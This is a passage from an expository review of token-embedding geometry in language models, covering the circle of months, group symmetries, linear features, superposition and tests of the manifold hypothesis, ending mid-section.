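The months appear in partly different contexts, and their arrangement comes from a regular pattern in those differences. Karkada and colleagues assume that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. January and February then have the same entry in M as November and December. The researchers call this translation symmetry because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the entry unchanged.

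We number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and write C(s) for the entry for two months that are s months apart, counting the short way round the year. Each row of the 12-by-12 matrix is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. This makes the matrix circulant, and the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are always waves.

To see why, take a wave with k peaks per year, φ(n) = cos(30° · k · n), and multiply it by row m of the matrix. For each s from 1 to 5, two months are s months away from month m, one before it and one after. Together they contribute

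C(s) · [cos(30° k (m + s)) + cos(30° k (m − s))] = 2 C(s) cos(30° k s) · cos(30° k m)

The last factor is the wave's own value at month m. The month itself and the month half a year away each contribute a multiple of the same factor. The matrix therefore returns the original wave multiplied by

λ_k = C(0) + 2 [C(1) cos(30° k) + … + C(5) cos(150° k)] + C(6) cos(180° k)

The sine wave sin(30° · k · n) gives the same result with the same λ_k. Each k from 1 to 5 therefore gives two coordinates of equal amplitude, a cosine and a sine. A point whose coordinates are the cosine and sine of an angle lies on a circle.

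For example, suppose C(0) is 1 and C halves with every month of separation, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. Then λ_1 is 1.98, λ_2 is 0.98, λ_3 is 0.61, and the rest are smaller. After scaling each wave to length 1, the first circle has a radius of √(1.98/6) = 0.575 and the second √(0.98/6) = 0.405.

| Month | Angle on first circle | Coordinates | Angle on second circle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
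| January | 0° | (0.575, 0) | 0° | (0.405, 0) |
| April | 90° | (0, 0.575) | 180° | (−0.405, 0) |
| July | 180° | (−0.575, 0) | 360° | (0.405, 0) |
| October | 270° | (0, −0.575) | 540° | (−0.405, 0) |

The constant wave, k = 0, also has a large eigenvalue, but it gives all twelve months the same coordinate and disappears when we subtract the months' average. A plot of the two strongest remaining directions then shows the months in calendar order around a circle. The second circle goes round twice a year, so January and July coincide on it. Using one of its coordinates as height bends the first circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringles crisp.

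Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, computed M for the months from 17 million words of Wikipedia. Because "may" is usually a verb, they first had to remove most occurrences of it, keeping only those next to numbers or other months. After they subtracted the average, the four largest eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76, where perfect symmetry would give two equal pairs. Successive months were typically 31° apart on the first circle and 66° apart on the second, compared with the predicted 30° and 60°. The average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.96.

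### Years, maps and missing months

Years do not wrap around, so their curve has two ends. Karkada and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and found that the co-occurrence of two years falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. The eigenvectors are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles over the range of years. Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two coordinates trace a smooth open curve and later ones add ripples. The measured curve has kinks at the two world wars because the many articles about those years break the symmetry.

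This also explains why a date is easy to read from a vector. The slowest wave rises from one end of the period to the other, so it is a rough measure of time. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates fitted to known examples, can combine it with faster waves to get closer to the exact year, much as a Fourier series builds a straight line out of sines. The same applies to maps, but they need more waves for the same precision because they have two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built a matrix using only the distances between states. Its main eigenvectors varied across the map much like those of the real word vectors.

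The proofs assume that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the actual matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues can relax this assumption, but they then need a symmetry condition that is harder to check. In the simpler version, which keeps the assumption, the predicted shapes and relative sizes of the waves match the data, but the absolute sizes usually do not.

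More surprisingly, the months form a circle even without any information about how often they occur together. Karkada and colleagues set all the entries of M between months to zero, as if the months occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. They describe this as removing every sentence that contains two months, but removing sentences would also change how often the months occur with other words, which zeroing the entries does not. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words from the edited matrix. Leaving aside May, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the original values of the entries set to zero.

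The rest of the vocabulary still contains the information. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". If many words vary with the season, the seasonal waves appear in all of their rows, and the corresponding eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit changes only 144 entries, each by at most 2, so it cannot shift any eigenvalue by more than 24. With enough seasonal words, this is too little to disturb the strongest eigenvectors. The result depends on limiting the number of dimensions. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the zeros too, but with 1,000 they capture only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix.

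Two smaller tests support this explanation. When Karkada and colleagues added ten strongly seasonal words to the edited month matrix, the months formed a circle. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not restore the order.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025) had similarly explained why "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This pattern also persists when the training text contains none of the relevant word pairs. In the paper's model, each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that affect how often it appears with words across the whole vocabulary. Such attributes produce parallelograms, whereas a continuous attribute such as the time of year produces a curve.

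### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts along a line or circle to any symmetry group, a set of transformations that can be combined and reversed. If M stays the same when these transformations rearrange the words, the group determines what form the eigenvectors can take. They consist of entries from the group's irreducible representations, the basic building blocks of every way the group can act on vectors. For the twelve shifts of the calendar, these are the sines and cosines derived above. The text determines only the size of each component and, for more complicated groups, how some components mix.

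The second example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Shifting every note by the same interval turns one chord into another of the same type, and mirroring the notes turns major into minor. A matrix with this symmetry has 19 free numbers instead of 300, yet it explains 82% of the variation in the chords' actual co-occurrence. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major and one for minor chords. In the strongest pair of dimensions, these circles follow the circle of fifths from music theory, and the average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors is 0.98. In the third layer of ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, it is 0.91.

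For stars and constellations, the relevant transformations are rotations of the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the coordinates are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sines and cosines. The first three place the objects on a globe. Storan and colleagues found this globe in activations from layer 72 of the language model Mistral Large 2. The cosine between predicted and actual positions averaged 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

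The evidence that ordinary text produces the globe is weaker. Word vectors from four astronomy books reached a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects, but Storan and colleagues had chosen these four out of 24 because co-occurrence in them tracked positions in the sky. Co-occurrence in the 17 million words of Wikipedia did not. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much text like that in the four books would produce a globe as clear as the language model's, and a large model could plausibly have been trained on that much.

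The theory applies only to families of words whose statistics have a symmetry, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families have none. The theorems also do not cover language models, so the theory's agreement with their activations is an empirical finding.

### How much of this is in the token matrix

The evidence on spelling variants comes from input matrices, but most evidence on circles and curves in language models comes from deeper layers. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and found that the months formed a circle in the residual stream at the last token, after the model's layers had processed it. When the prompt was only the name of a month, May stayed out of place in every layer, but with the full sentence it moved towards its place on the circle. The input vector for "May" represents both the month and the verb, and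 the layers can't separate them without context.

Gemma's token matrix has no curve for years because the tokeniser splits each year into single digits, so "1776" has no vector of its own until the layers combine its digits. The splitting also affects the activations, where years with the same final digits resemble each other. With US states, the strongest pattern in the activations reflected whether the name had one token or two, and Karkada and colleagues left this pattern out of the comparison.

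In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much geographic information is present before the first layer. He fitted linear probes to predict the latitudes and longitudes of places around the world and tested them on about 6,700 other places. The table shows the share of variation the probes explained (R²).

| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, a word-embedding model | 0.47 | 0.53 |
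| Pythia-2.8B, input vector of the name's last token | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 24 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B, input vector of the name's last token | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average position of the place's true country | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The input vectors thus contain about as much geographic information as ordinary word vectors, and the layers add the rest. This is a lot for the last token of a name, which is often only a fragment, but the endings of place names presumably indicate the language. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name raised the figures only slightly, to between 0.52 and 0.60.

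The last row of the table shows that knowing the country is almost enough to explain the coordinates. Within a country, latitudes predicted from the input vectors correlated with the true ones at only about 0.1. The map in the token matrix is therefore mostly a rough sorting by region. This is compatible with co-occurrence as the cause, but not quite with translation symmetry. Two towns on either side of a border may be close together and still appear in different contexts because their languages and institutions differ.

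A simplified GPT model shows why a theory of word2vec might apply to token matrices at all. Without any layers, the score of token i after token j would be e_j · u_i, the product of an input and an output vector. The best predictions would make this score equal to

log [P(j then i) / (P_j P_i)] + log P_i

apart from a number that depends only on j. The first term compares co-occurrence with chance, as M does, but it counts only tokens that directly follow each other. This might be why "running" is further from "run" than "Run" is. "Run" and "run" can often precede the same words, whereas "running" has a different grammatical role, and immediate neighbours are more sensitive to grammar than the 16 words on either side that Karkada and colleagues counted. In a real GPT model, the layers in between loosen the connection, so this is only a reason to expect a similar arrangement.

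Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Storan and colleagues looked for the circle in the token matrix of a GPT model. This would be easy to do for any open model in which each month is a single token, by subtracting the average of the twelve months' rows from each row and plotting them along the two directions in which they vary most. May should be out of place. It would not matter that one month rarely follows another directly, because seasonal words alone can produce the circle.

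The theory also explains little about the empty regions between tokens. M has one row per word, so its eigenvectors give positions only to words. Some gaps along the curves do have an obvious meaning. When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 lined up along a closed curve. But almost all of the space is far from any such curve, and co-occurrence statistics predict neither a meaning for a point there nor what a model will do with it.

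## What linear features and superposition predict

Under the linear representation hypothesis and superposition, concepts correspond to directions that run through the whole embedding space. Unlike co-occurrence statistics, both therefore also apply to points that are not token embeddings.

### Concepts as directions in the output matrix

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a precise form. They define a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same. Changing male to female, for example, turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". The concept has a direction c in the output matrix if every such pair differs by a positive multiple of c:

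u(queen) − u(king) = α c, with α > 0

The number α can vary from pair to pair. The softmax denominators cancel when we divide one probability by another, so log(P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (u(queen) − u(king)) = α h · c. A single dot product with the final vector h therefore gives the odds between the two words, so c is a linear probe for gender.

To steer the model, we add a second direction, s, to h. Adding s should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" but leave the odds of "roi" (French for "king") over "king" unchanged. This requires s · c > 0 and s · c′ = 0, where c′ is the direction of any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language. In general, s and c are different vectors.

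Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the output matrix of Llama-2-7B, using 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They estimated a concept's direction from all pairs but one and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

### Predictions do not fix the geometry

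The definition doesn't mention lengths or angles, and the model's predictions don't determine them. Suppose we replace every output vector u_i with A u_i + β, where A is any invertible matrix and β any constant vector. We also replace h with A⁻ᵀ h, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The score of token i becomes

(A⁻ᵀ h) · (A u_i + β) = h · u_i + (A⁻ᵀ h) · β

The last term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. The example below has two tokens and two dimensions. The matrix A turns (x, y) into (x + y, y), and β is (5, 5).

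| | u_1 | u_2 | Cosine | h | Scores | Probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (2, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0.73 |
| After A | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | (2, −1) | 2 and 1 | 0.73 |
| After A and β | (6, 5) | (6, 6) | 0.996 | (2, −1) | 7 and 6 | 0.73 |

The two output vectors start at a right angle and end up almost parallel and about eight times as long, but the prediction stays the same. So we cannot determine from a model's predictions alone whether its output vectors form a thin shell, where their centroid lies, or which tokens are nearest neighbours.

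Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sorted common measurements by which transformations preserve them. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve cosines between directions. Rotation and shifting all the vectors together preserve distances between vectors, but only rotation preserves norms measured from the origin. Any A and β preserve the dimension of a subspace. They also preserve weighted averages, so a token inside the convex hull of the others stays inside it. Parallelograms such as "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" remain parallelograms. A circle of months may become an ellipse, but the months keep their order.

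### What fixes the geometry in practice

A real network has less freedom than this. Its final normalisation puts vectors on a sphere and then stretches them along the coordinate axes by learned numbers g_k. Changing g_k can compensate for stretching the output matrix along those axes, and earlier layers can compensate for some rotations. But a shear like A in the example generally requires final vectors that the normalisation cannot produce. The constant β remains free only if the output matrix is separate.

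Weight decay penalises the sum of squared entries, so it favours some of the equivalent matrices over others. Among all shifted copies of a matrix, the one with its centroid at zero has the smallest sum, so decay pulls the centroid towards the origin. Rotated copies all have the same sum, so decay does not distinguish between them. The result also depends on the optimiser. Plain gradient descent would follow the same path in rotated coordinates but a different one in stretched coordinates. Adam rescales each coordinate separately, so even a rotation changes the result.

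The geometry of a trained matrix is therefore real, but it reflects the training recipe as well as the language. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers must show a geometric property is stable across training runs before attributing it to anything more general than one run. The offset in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's experiments comes closer to meeting this standard because they trained each small model three times, whereas GPT-J's offset comes from a single training run.

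Input vectors are more constrained because they enter the residual stream directly. However, doubling all of them, along with everything the layers add, changes nothing after normalisation except for the effect of the tiny constant ε. Absolute norms are therefore arbitrary in the input matrix too, but the ratio of the offset to the typical distance from the centroid is not. Models that subtract the mean before every layer, such as GPT-J, are also unaffected by any offset that adds the same number to all entries of a vector.

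### A geometry based on meaning

Since training doesn't single out a natural way to measure angles, Park and colleagues propose choosing one in which independent concepts are perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product. To find it, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept doesn't help predict its value on an independent one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they take the simplest:

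⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which measures how widely they spread in each direction. Dividing by the spread has the same effect as first whitening the vectors, or reshaping their cloud until it is equally wide in all directions. The result doesn't depend on A or β, because Σ changes along with the vectors and the changes cancel. The formula also turns a probe into a steering direction, s = Σ⁻¹ c. When Park and colleagues added enough of the male-to-female direction to the final vector for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

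In Llama-2, most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but ordinary angles gave similar results. Park and colleagues suspect that the random starting matrix or some side effect of training keeps the cloud about equally wide in all directions. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but ordinary angles did not. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma ties its input and output matrices, so the position of the origin matters on the input side.

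*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where the theory doesn't predict them. We should expect this after whitening, because random directions in a cloud that is equally wide in every direction are nearly perpendicular. The alignment of word pairs is better evidence, since random pairs don't show it.

The formula also failed a practical test. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) used whitening to transfer concept directions between languages in 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening with the real Σ beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, while a fake Σ with the same spreads but random directions beat it in 51.0%. The specific directions of the causal inner product did not help with this task, although independent concepts could still be perpendicular under it.

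### More features than dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used small artificial models to show how superposition lets networks store more features than they have dimensions, provided the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. The features' directions then overlap slightly, which does little harm if few features are active at once.

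*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a way to count the available directions. If we make m vectors whose entries have equal size and random signs, the probability that a given pair has an absolute cosine above a limit μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2), where d is the number of dimensions. There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so if m is below exp(dμ²/4), at least one such set keeps every pair within the limit. In GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees 28,000 directions for a limit of 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ for a limit of 0.2. In the 768 dimensions of small GPT-2, a limit of 0.2 guarantees only about 2,200.

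The model must also be able to read the features. If a vector is the sum of ten active features of length 1, with cosines of up to 0.1 between them, the other nine can distort the reading of the tenth by as much as 0.9. Garg and colleagues proved that reliable linear reading requires the number of dimensions to grow roughly with the square of the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the total number, so the limiting factor is how many features a single vector combines.

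Superposition therefore predicts that feature directions are spread out, but not that token vectors are. A token vector would be a sum of features, and tokens that share features should have positive cosines. Near-right angles between unrelated tokens fit this account but aren't evidence for it, because a random matrix has them too.

Even feature directions can all share a large common component. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which each feature's vector is the sum of its own part and a shared vector three times as long. Any two of these feature vectors then have a cosine of about 0.9. The features remain readable because the probes are almost perpendicular to the shared vector. Such arrangements are impossible if the lengths of both features and probes have to stay close to 1. A shared offset is therefore compatible with linear features, but the theory doesn't require one.

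### First letters in GPT-J

GPT-J's input matrix provides direct evidence of linear features. In 2022, Kaushal and Mahowald showed that small neural networks could predict from a token's vector which letters the token contains. MW and JB found in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings* that linear probes can do this too. They also trained a probe for each of the 26 possible first letters. According to mwatkins, choosing the letter whose probe direction has the highest cosine with the token's vector identifies the first letter correctly 98% of the time. Linear probes can thus recover letters easily despite GPT-J's large offset, as the construction by Garg and colleagues allows.

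The 26 directions have about 106,000 adjustable numbers, twice as many as there are tokens, so a high score would mean little on tokens used to fit them. Changing the vectors is a stronger test, because it can show whether the model uses the directions. If v is the direction for a letter, scaled to length 1, the altered vector is

e′ = e − k (e · v) v

Setting k = 1 removes the part of e along v, and k = 2 reverses it. Larger values push the token further from the letter. After a suitable change to the vector of "icon", GPT-J's output no longer gave I as the word's first letter.

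The token almost always kept its meaning when the change was just large enough to remove the first letter. GPT-J defined " hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility, and this definition stayed the same when the H direction was subtracted up to k = 10. The definition became circular at k = 20 ("a feeling of hatred") and changed to "a person who is not a member of a particular group" at k = 40. Spelling and meaning are therefore largely separable in the input vector, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The later loss of meaning is unrelated to spelling, because mwatkins saw the same loss when pushing tokens in random directions.

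### Singular directions of the output matrix

Linear probes find only the concepts a researcher looks for, whereas a singular value decomposition extracts perpendicular directions from the matrix itself, ordered by how much the token vectors extend along them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) applied this method to three output matrices and listed the 20 highest-scoring tokens on each of the first 30 directions. The table shows the two largest singular values and the tokens on the most coherent directions, with the average cosine between those tokens.

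| Model | Matrices | Largest values | Typical tokens | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | separate | 21.8, 11.4 | punctuation and short words | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | tied | 409.7, 107.2 | English spellings with the old long s | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | tied | 135.4, 22.9 | Korean characters | about 0.65 |

Other directions in gpt-oss collect software terms, words from technical specifications, or numbers. Some are harder to interpret, such as one that combines "auditor" with "Avatar" and "vamp". Such mixtures are unsurprising because singular directions have to be perpendicular, even if the directions of real concepts are not.

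Miyashita interprets the differences between the models as signs of their training text and design. The offset is a simpler explanation for the largest values. Miyashita did not subtract the centroid, and a shared offset then makes the first singular value stand out, as it does in the two tied models. Training also pushes rare tokens in a common direction, so the old spellings in Gemma could top the list because they are rare, and may not be evidence of a large share of old books in its training text. The prompts that Land and Bartolo use to confirm under-trained tokens could test this.

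The same figures show how arbitrary absolute norms are. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared row lengths, so the root-mean-square length of gpt-oss's output vectors is at most 0.62, while its input vectors are about 98 long by the earlier estimate.

Directions with small singular values can still matter for prediction. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) first subtracted the centroid, which cannot affect predictions, and divided the directions of ten models into 20 bands. Xu then replaced the final vector's values in the weakest band with average ones. This changed the scores less than equally large changes in random directions, but it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The vocabulary as a whole varies little in these weak directions, but the leading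 candidates for the next word, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", often differ there. A plot of the two or three strongest directions can therefore miss distinctions that affect the model's predictions.

Concepts also have different geometry on the two sides of the dot product, the output vectors and the final activations. In four models, Acharya and colleagues found that differences between output vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", tend to align with the strong directions, those in which the vocabulary varies most. Concept directions among the final activations tended towards the weak directions, where the vocabulary varies least, in all 17 models. Random directions did too, however, and the concept directions showed a stronger tendency than random ones in only 13. The formula s = Σ⁻¹ c predicts this contrast between the two sides because it shrinks components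 along the strong directions and enlarges those along the weak ones.

### Features that are not single directions

The twelve months form a circle, so they need two directions instead of one. *Probability Signature* (2025) reports a similar ring in the output matrix of a small model trained on arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around. Yao and colleagues still count such a feature as linear, since it occupies a flat two-dimensional subspace. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) goes further with a weak form of the hypothesis, in which a vector is a sum of points from nearly perpendicular surfaces, some of them straight lines and others curved. This version allows circles and curves of any shape but, unlike co-occurrence statistics, doesn't predict which concepts will form them.

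| Regularity | Linear features and superposition | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thin shells, empty space | allowed | High dimension produces both without any features |
| Offset | allowed | Probes can ignore a shared vector |
| Inliers and edge tokens | not addressed | Their positions depend on training, not on concepts |
| Clusters of spelling variants | partly predicted | Tokens with nearly the same features must be close, but the theory doesn't say which features dominate |
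| Circle of months | allowed | It needs a two-dimensional feature |
| Definitions of empty points | not addressed | The theory doesn't say which definition a model will give |

If a token vector is a constant plus a sum of features, a token with no features would lie at the constant, as the inliers in GPT-J seem to. But many glitch tokens in GPT-2 XL are at the outer edge of the cloud, so a lack of features doesn't explain the position of glitch tokens in general.

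The linear-feature and superposition hypotheses offer a way to read vectors at points where no token lies, but they don't predict any particular reading. Every point has a dot product with every feature direction. At a random point around GPT-J's centroid, the typical cosine with any given direction is only 0.016, so thousands of features are weakly present and none stands out. Superposition might explain why a model can describe such a point at all, but not why the description is so often of a person who belongs to a group.

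## Whether tokens lie on a smooth surface

The circle of months and the curve of years are smooth and one-dimensional. The manifold hypothesis is that the whole vocabulary lies on or near a smooth, low-dimensional surface. If so, points on the surface between tokens might represent meanings that have no word, while points off the surface would represent nothing. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the hypothesis on the input matrices of four open models and rejected it for all of them.

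### Reading dimension from a count of neighbours

A manifold is a shape that looks like flat space of some dimension n when we zoom in on any of its points. A circle is a manifold with n = 1, and the surface of a ball is one with n = 2. Two crossing lines do not form a manifold, because their meeting point looks like a cross at every magnification. The local dimension n is the same everywhere on a connected manifold.

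If tokens cover such a shape evenly, the number N(r) of tokens within distance r of a given token grows in proportion to r to the power n. Taking logarithms gives

log N(r) = n log r + constant

so the slope of a plot of log N(r) against log r is the local dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet.

This works only while the ball of radius r is small compared with the bends in the surface. The limit is the surface's reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius 5 has a reach of 5, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. A sheet that folds back to within 0.2 of itself has a reach of at most 0.1. At radii well below the reach, the plot should be a straight line.

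Robinson and colleagues also tested a more permissive hypothesis, that the tokens form a fibre bundle. A long strip of paper, two units wide, is a simple example. Around a point on its midline, increasing the radius from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the area inside the ball. Increasing it from 10 to 20 only roughly doubles the area, because the ball extends past both edges of the strip. The slope of log area against log radius therefore falls from 2 to 1. The strip's length is the base and its width is the fibre. In a fibre bundle, the fibres over nearby points of the base all have the same form. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the base often corresponds to signal and the fibre to noise.

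On a fibre bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows, but it cannot rise. If a thread were attached to the strip, the slope around a point on the thread would be 1 until the ball reached the strip, and then it would rise.

The test computes distances between all pairs of tokens, estimates the slope of each token's plot from neighbouring points, and looks for abrupt changes in that slope. An abrupt change below the reach is evidence against a manifold, and an abrupt increase is also evidence against a fibre bundle.

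Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with the GPT-2 tokens "#", "$" and "¢". The slopes for "#" and "$" change only in ways that a fibre bundle allows. The slope for "¢" changes twice, and one of those changes is a forbidden increase. But the p-value for this increase (the probability of so large a change arising by chance) is above their threshold of 0.001, so they do not report "¢" as a rejection.

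### The rejections

The table shows the paper's results for GPT-2, Pythia, the general-purpose model Mistral and the mathematics model Llemma. The third column, which is not from the paper, is for comparison with the second. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for smaller radii and the second for larger ones.

| Model (tokens) | Manifold rejections | 0.1% of tokens | Fibre-bundle rejections | Median local dimension |
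|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (50,257) | 68 | 50 | 12 and 7 | 389 and 14 |
| Llemma-7B (32,016) | 33 | 32 | 0 and 1 | 4,096 and 11 |
| Mistral-7B (32,016) | 40 | 32 | 1 and 2 | 48 and 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B (50,254) | 54 | 50 | 0 and 0 | 108 and 5 |

One exception is enough to refute a claim about every point of a surface, so the small number of rejections does not by itself undermine the conclusion. But more than 99.8% of tokens in each model gave no evidence against a manifold.

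The third column raises a more serious doubt. With a threshold of 0.001, a well-calibrated test flags about one token in 1,000 by chance, even on a perfectly smooth surface, so researchers who run thousands of tests apply a correction. Robinson and colleagues write that their p-values account for multiple testing, and in an early version of the paper they name the Holm–Bonferroni method. For GPT-2's vocabulary, this method requires the smallest uncorrected p-value to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

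If the published p-values are already corrected, chance cannot explain the 195 rejections, and it is a coincidence that they make up close to 0.1% of each vocabulary. If the p-values are uncorrected, only the rejection for the token "clojure" in Llemma would remain significant after correction. The released code could show whether the published values were corrected.

The rejected tokens have little in common. GPT-2's list includes "Xan", "chemist", " fry", "Disney" and " Vladimir", and Pythia's includes " psychotic", "1990" and " Hebrew". Robinson and colleagues note that many of them begin a word or are word fragments, but these two categories cover almost the whole vocabulary.

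### Words with several meanings

One proposed cause is that some words have several meanings. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020) argued this in *Topology of Word Embeddings* using the word "mole", whose vector should be close to those of "birthmark" and "counterspy", even though those two should be far from each other. They imagined a smooth space of meanings in which the points for different meanings of the same word are glued together, and called the result a pinched manifold. Removing a pinch point splits its immediate surroundings into separate pieces, whereas the surroundings of a point on a smooth sheet stay connected.

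They turned this into a measure of how many meanings a word has. To compute it, they took the word's nearest neighbours, excluding the word itself, projected them onto a sphere around the word, and recorded the distances at which separate groups of neighbours merged. The measure correlated well with the actual number of meanings.

Jakubowski and colleagues used fastText vectors, which do not depend on context, and expected a weaker effect in models that give a word different vectors in different sentences. A GPT model's embedding matrix also has only one vector per token, so the argument could apply to it, even if later layers separate the meanings.

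Robinson and colleagues found that several of the tokens that failed their fibre-bundle test have more than one meaning or use. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" is part of "launder", which can refer to clothes or money. But the test also rejected " Malaysian", " laughable" and " nuance", which are not obviously ambiguous, and they did not check whether rejected tokens have more meanings than other tokens.

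A comparison of Llemma and Mistral also counts against this explanation. The two models have the same set of tokens, but their lists have no legible tokens in common. If multiple meanings caused the irregularities, we would expect some overlap. Robinson and colleagues attribute the difference to training, but false alarms would also produce two unrelated lists.

### Which smooth surfaces the test can rule out

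A smooth curve can pass through all 50,257 of GPT-2's tokens if it bends sharply enough, so the manifold hypothesis can be tested only with a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend. The reach sets this limit, but it cannot be determined reliably from the data. Robinson and colleagues chose its value by inspecting the plots of a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that the true reach may be smaller, in which case a strongly curved manifold could still fit. Their more careful conclusion is that the tokens do not lie on a manifold with a large reach.

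Even that depends on what counts as a small radius. In the conference poster by Robinson and colleagues, the plots for "#", "$" and "¢" cover radii of roughly 3.6 to 4.0. In GPT-2 small, tokens are on average 3.39 from the centroid, and two unrelated tokens are typically about 4.8 apart. If the surface surrounded the centroid like a sphere, its reach would be about 3.4, and balls with the poster's radii would be too large for the test. A flatter surface with an edge could have a larger reach.

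Uneven spacing can also look like an irregularity, because the count measures volume only if the tokens cover the surface smoothly. Suppose a word has six spelling variants nearby and no other token until much further out. The word's plot is flat after the sixth variant and then rises steeply, even if the surface is smooth. Clusters of spelling variants are common in trained matrices, so this could affect many tokens.

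Robinson and colleagues say that when their test rejects a smooth surface, it gives no evidence about the type of irregularity, which could be a pinch, an edge or a junction of surfaces with different dimensions.

### The argument from varying dimension

Robinson and colleagues' second argument does not depend on individual rejections. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but the local dimensions they measured vary widely. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. The peak at the lowest dimension contains numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions, while most tokens in the peak at the highest dimension are word fragments.

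This argument goes back to a study of GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral by Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), *The structure of the token space for large language models*. They found a median dimension of 16 for GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for the rest. They concluded that the tokens lie on a stratified manifold, which consists of smooth pieces of different dimensions joined together. They also inferred from the curvature of the plots that the pieces are negatively curved, like a saddle. This inference relies on the same assumption of even spacing.

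In Llemma and Mistral, nearly half the tokens with digits had a local dimension of 0, meaning the count stayed flat as the radius grew. Robinson and colleagues call such tokens isolated and connect them with the two models' better arithmetic, since a model can more easily tell distant tokens apart. A simpler explanation for the isolation is that the two models' tokenisers have few tokens with digits. Llemma has 44 and Mistral 31, while GPT-2 has 1,694, including many years and round numbers that can be neighbours.

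A later paper, *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026), suggests that the high dimensions come mostly from a small cluster of short vectors near the origin. Like the inliers in GPT-J, these vectors are the nearest neighbours of most other tokens, and each of those tokens is nearly the same distance from all of them. As the ball around a token grows, it therefore takes in the whole cluster almost at once. The number of tokens inside the ball jumps, and the resulting steep slope looks like a high dimension.

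Methods that use only the two nearest neighbours have the same problem. On an n-dimensional manifold, the logarithm of the ratio of the second distance to the first averages 1/n. If a token's two nearest neighbours are 1.00 and 1.01 away, the estimate of n is about 100, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

Quemy reran the released test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the shortest tenth of the vectors.

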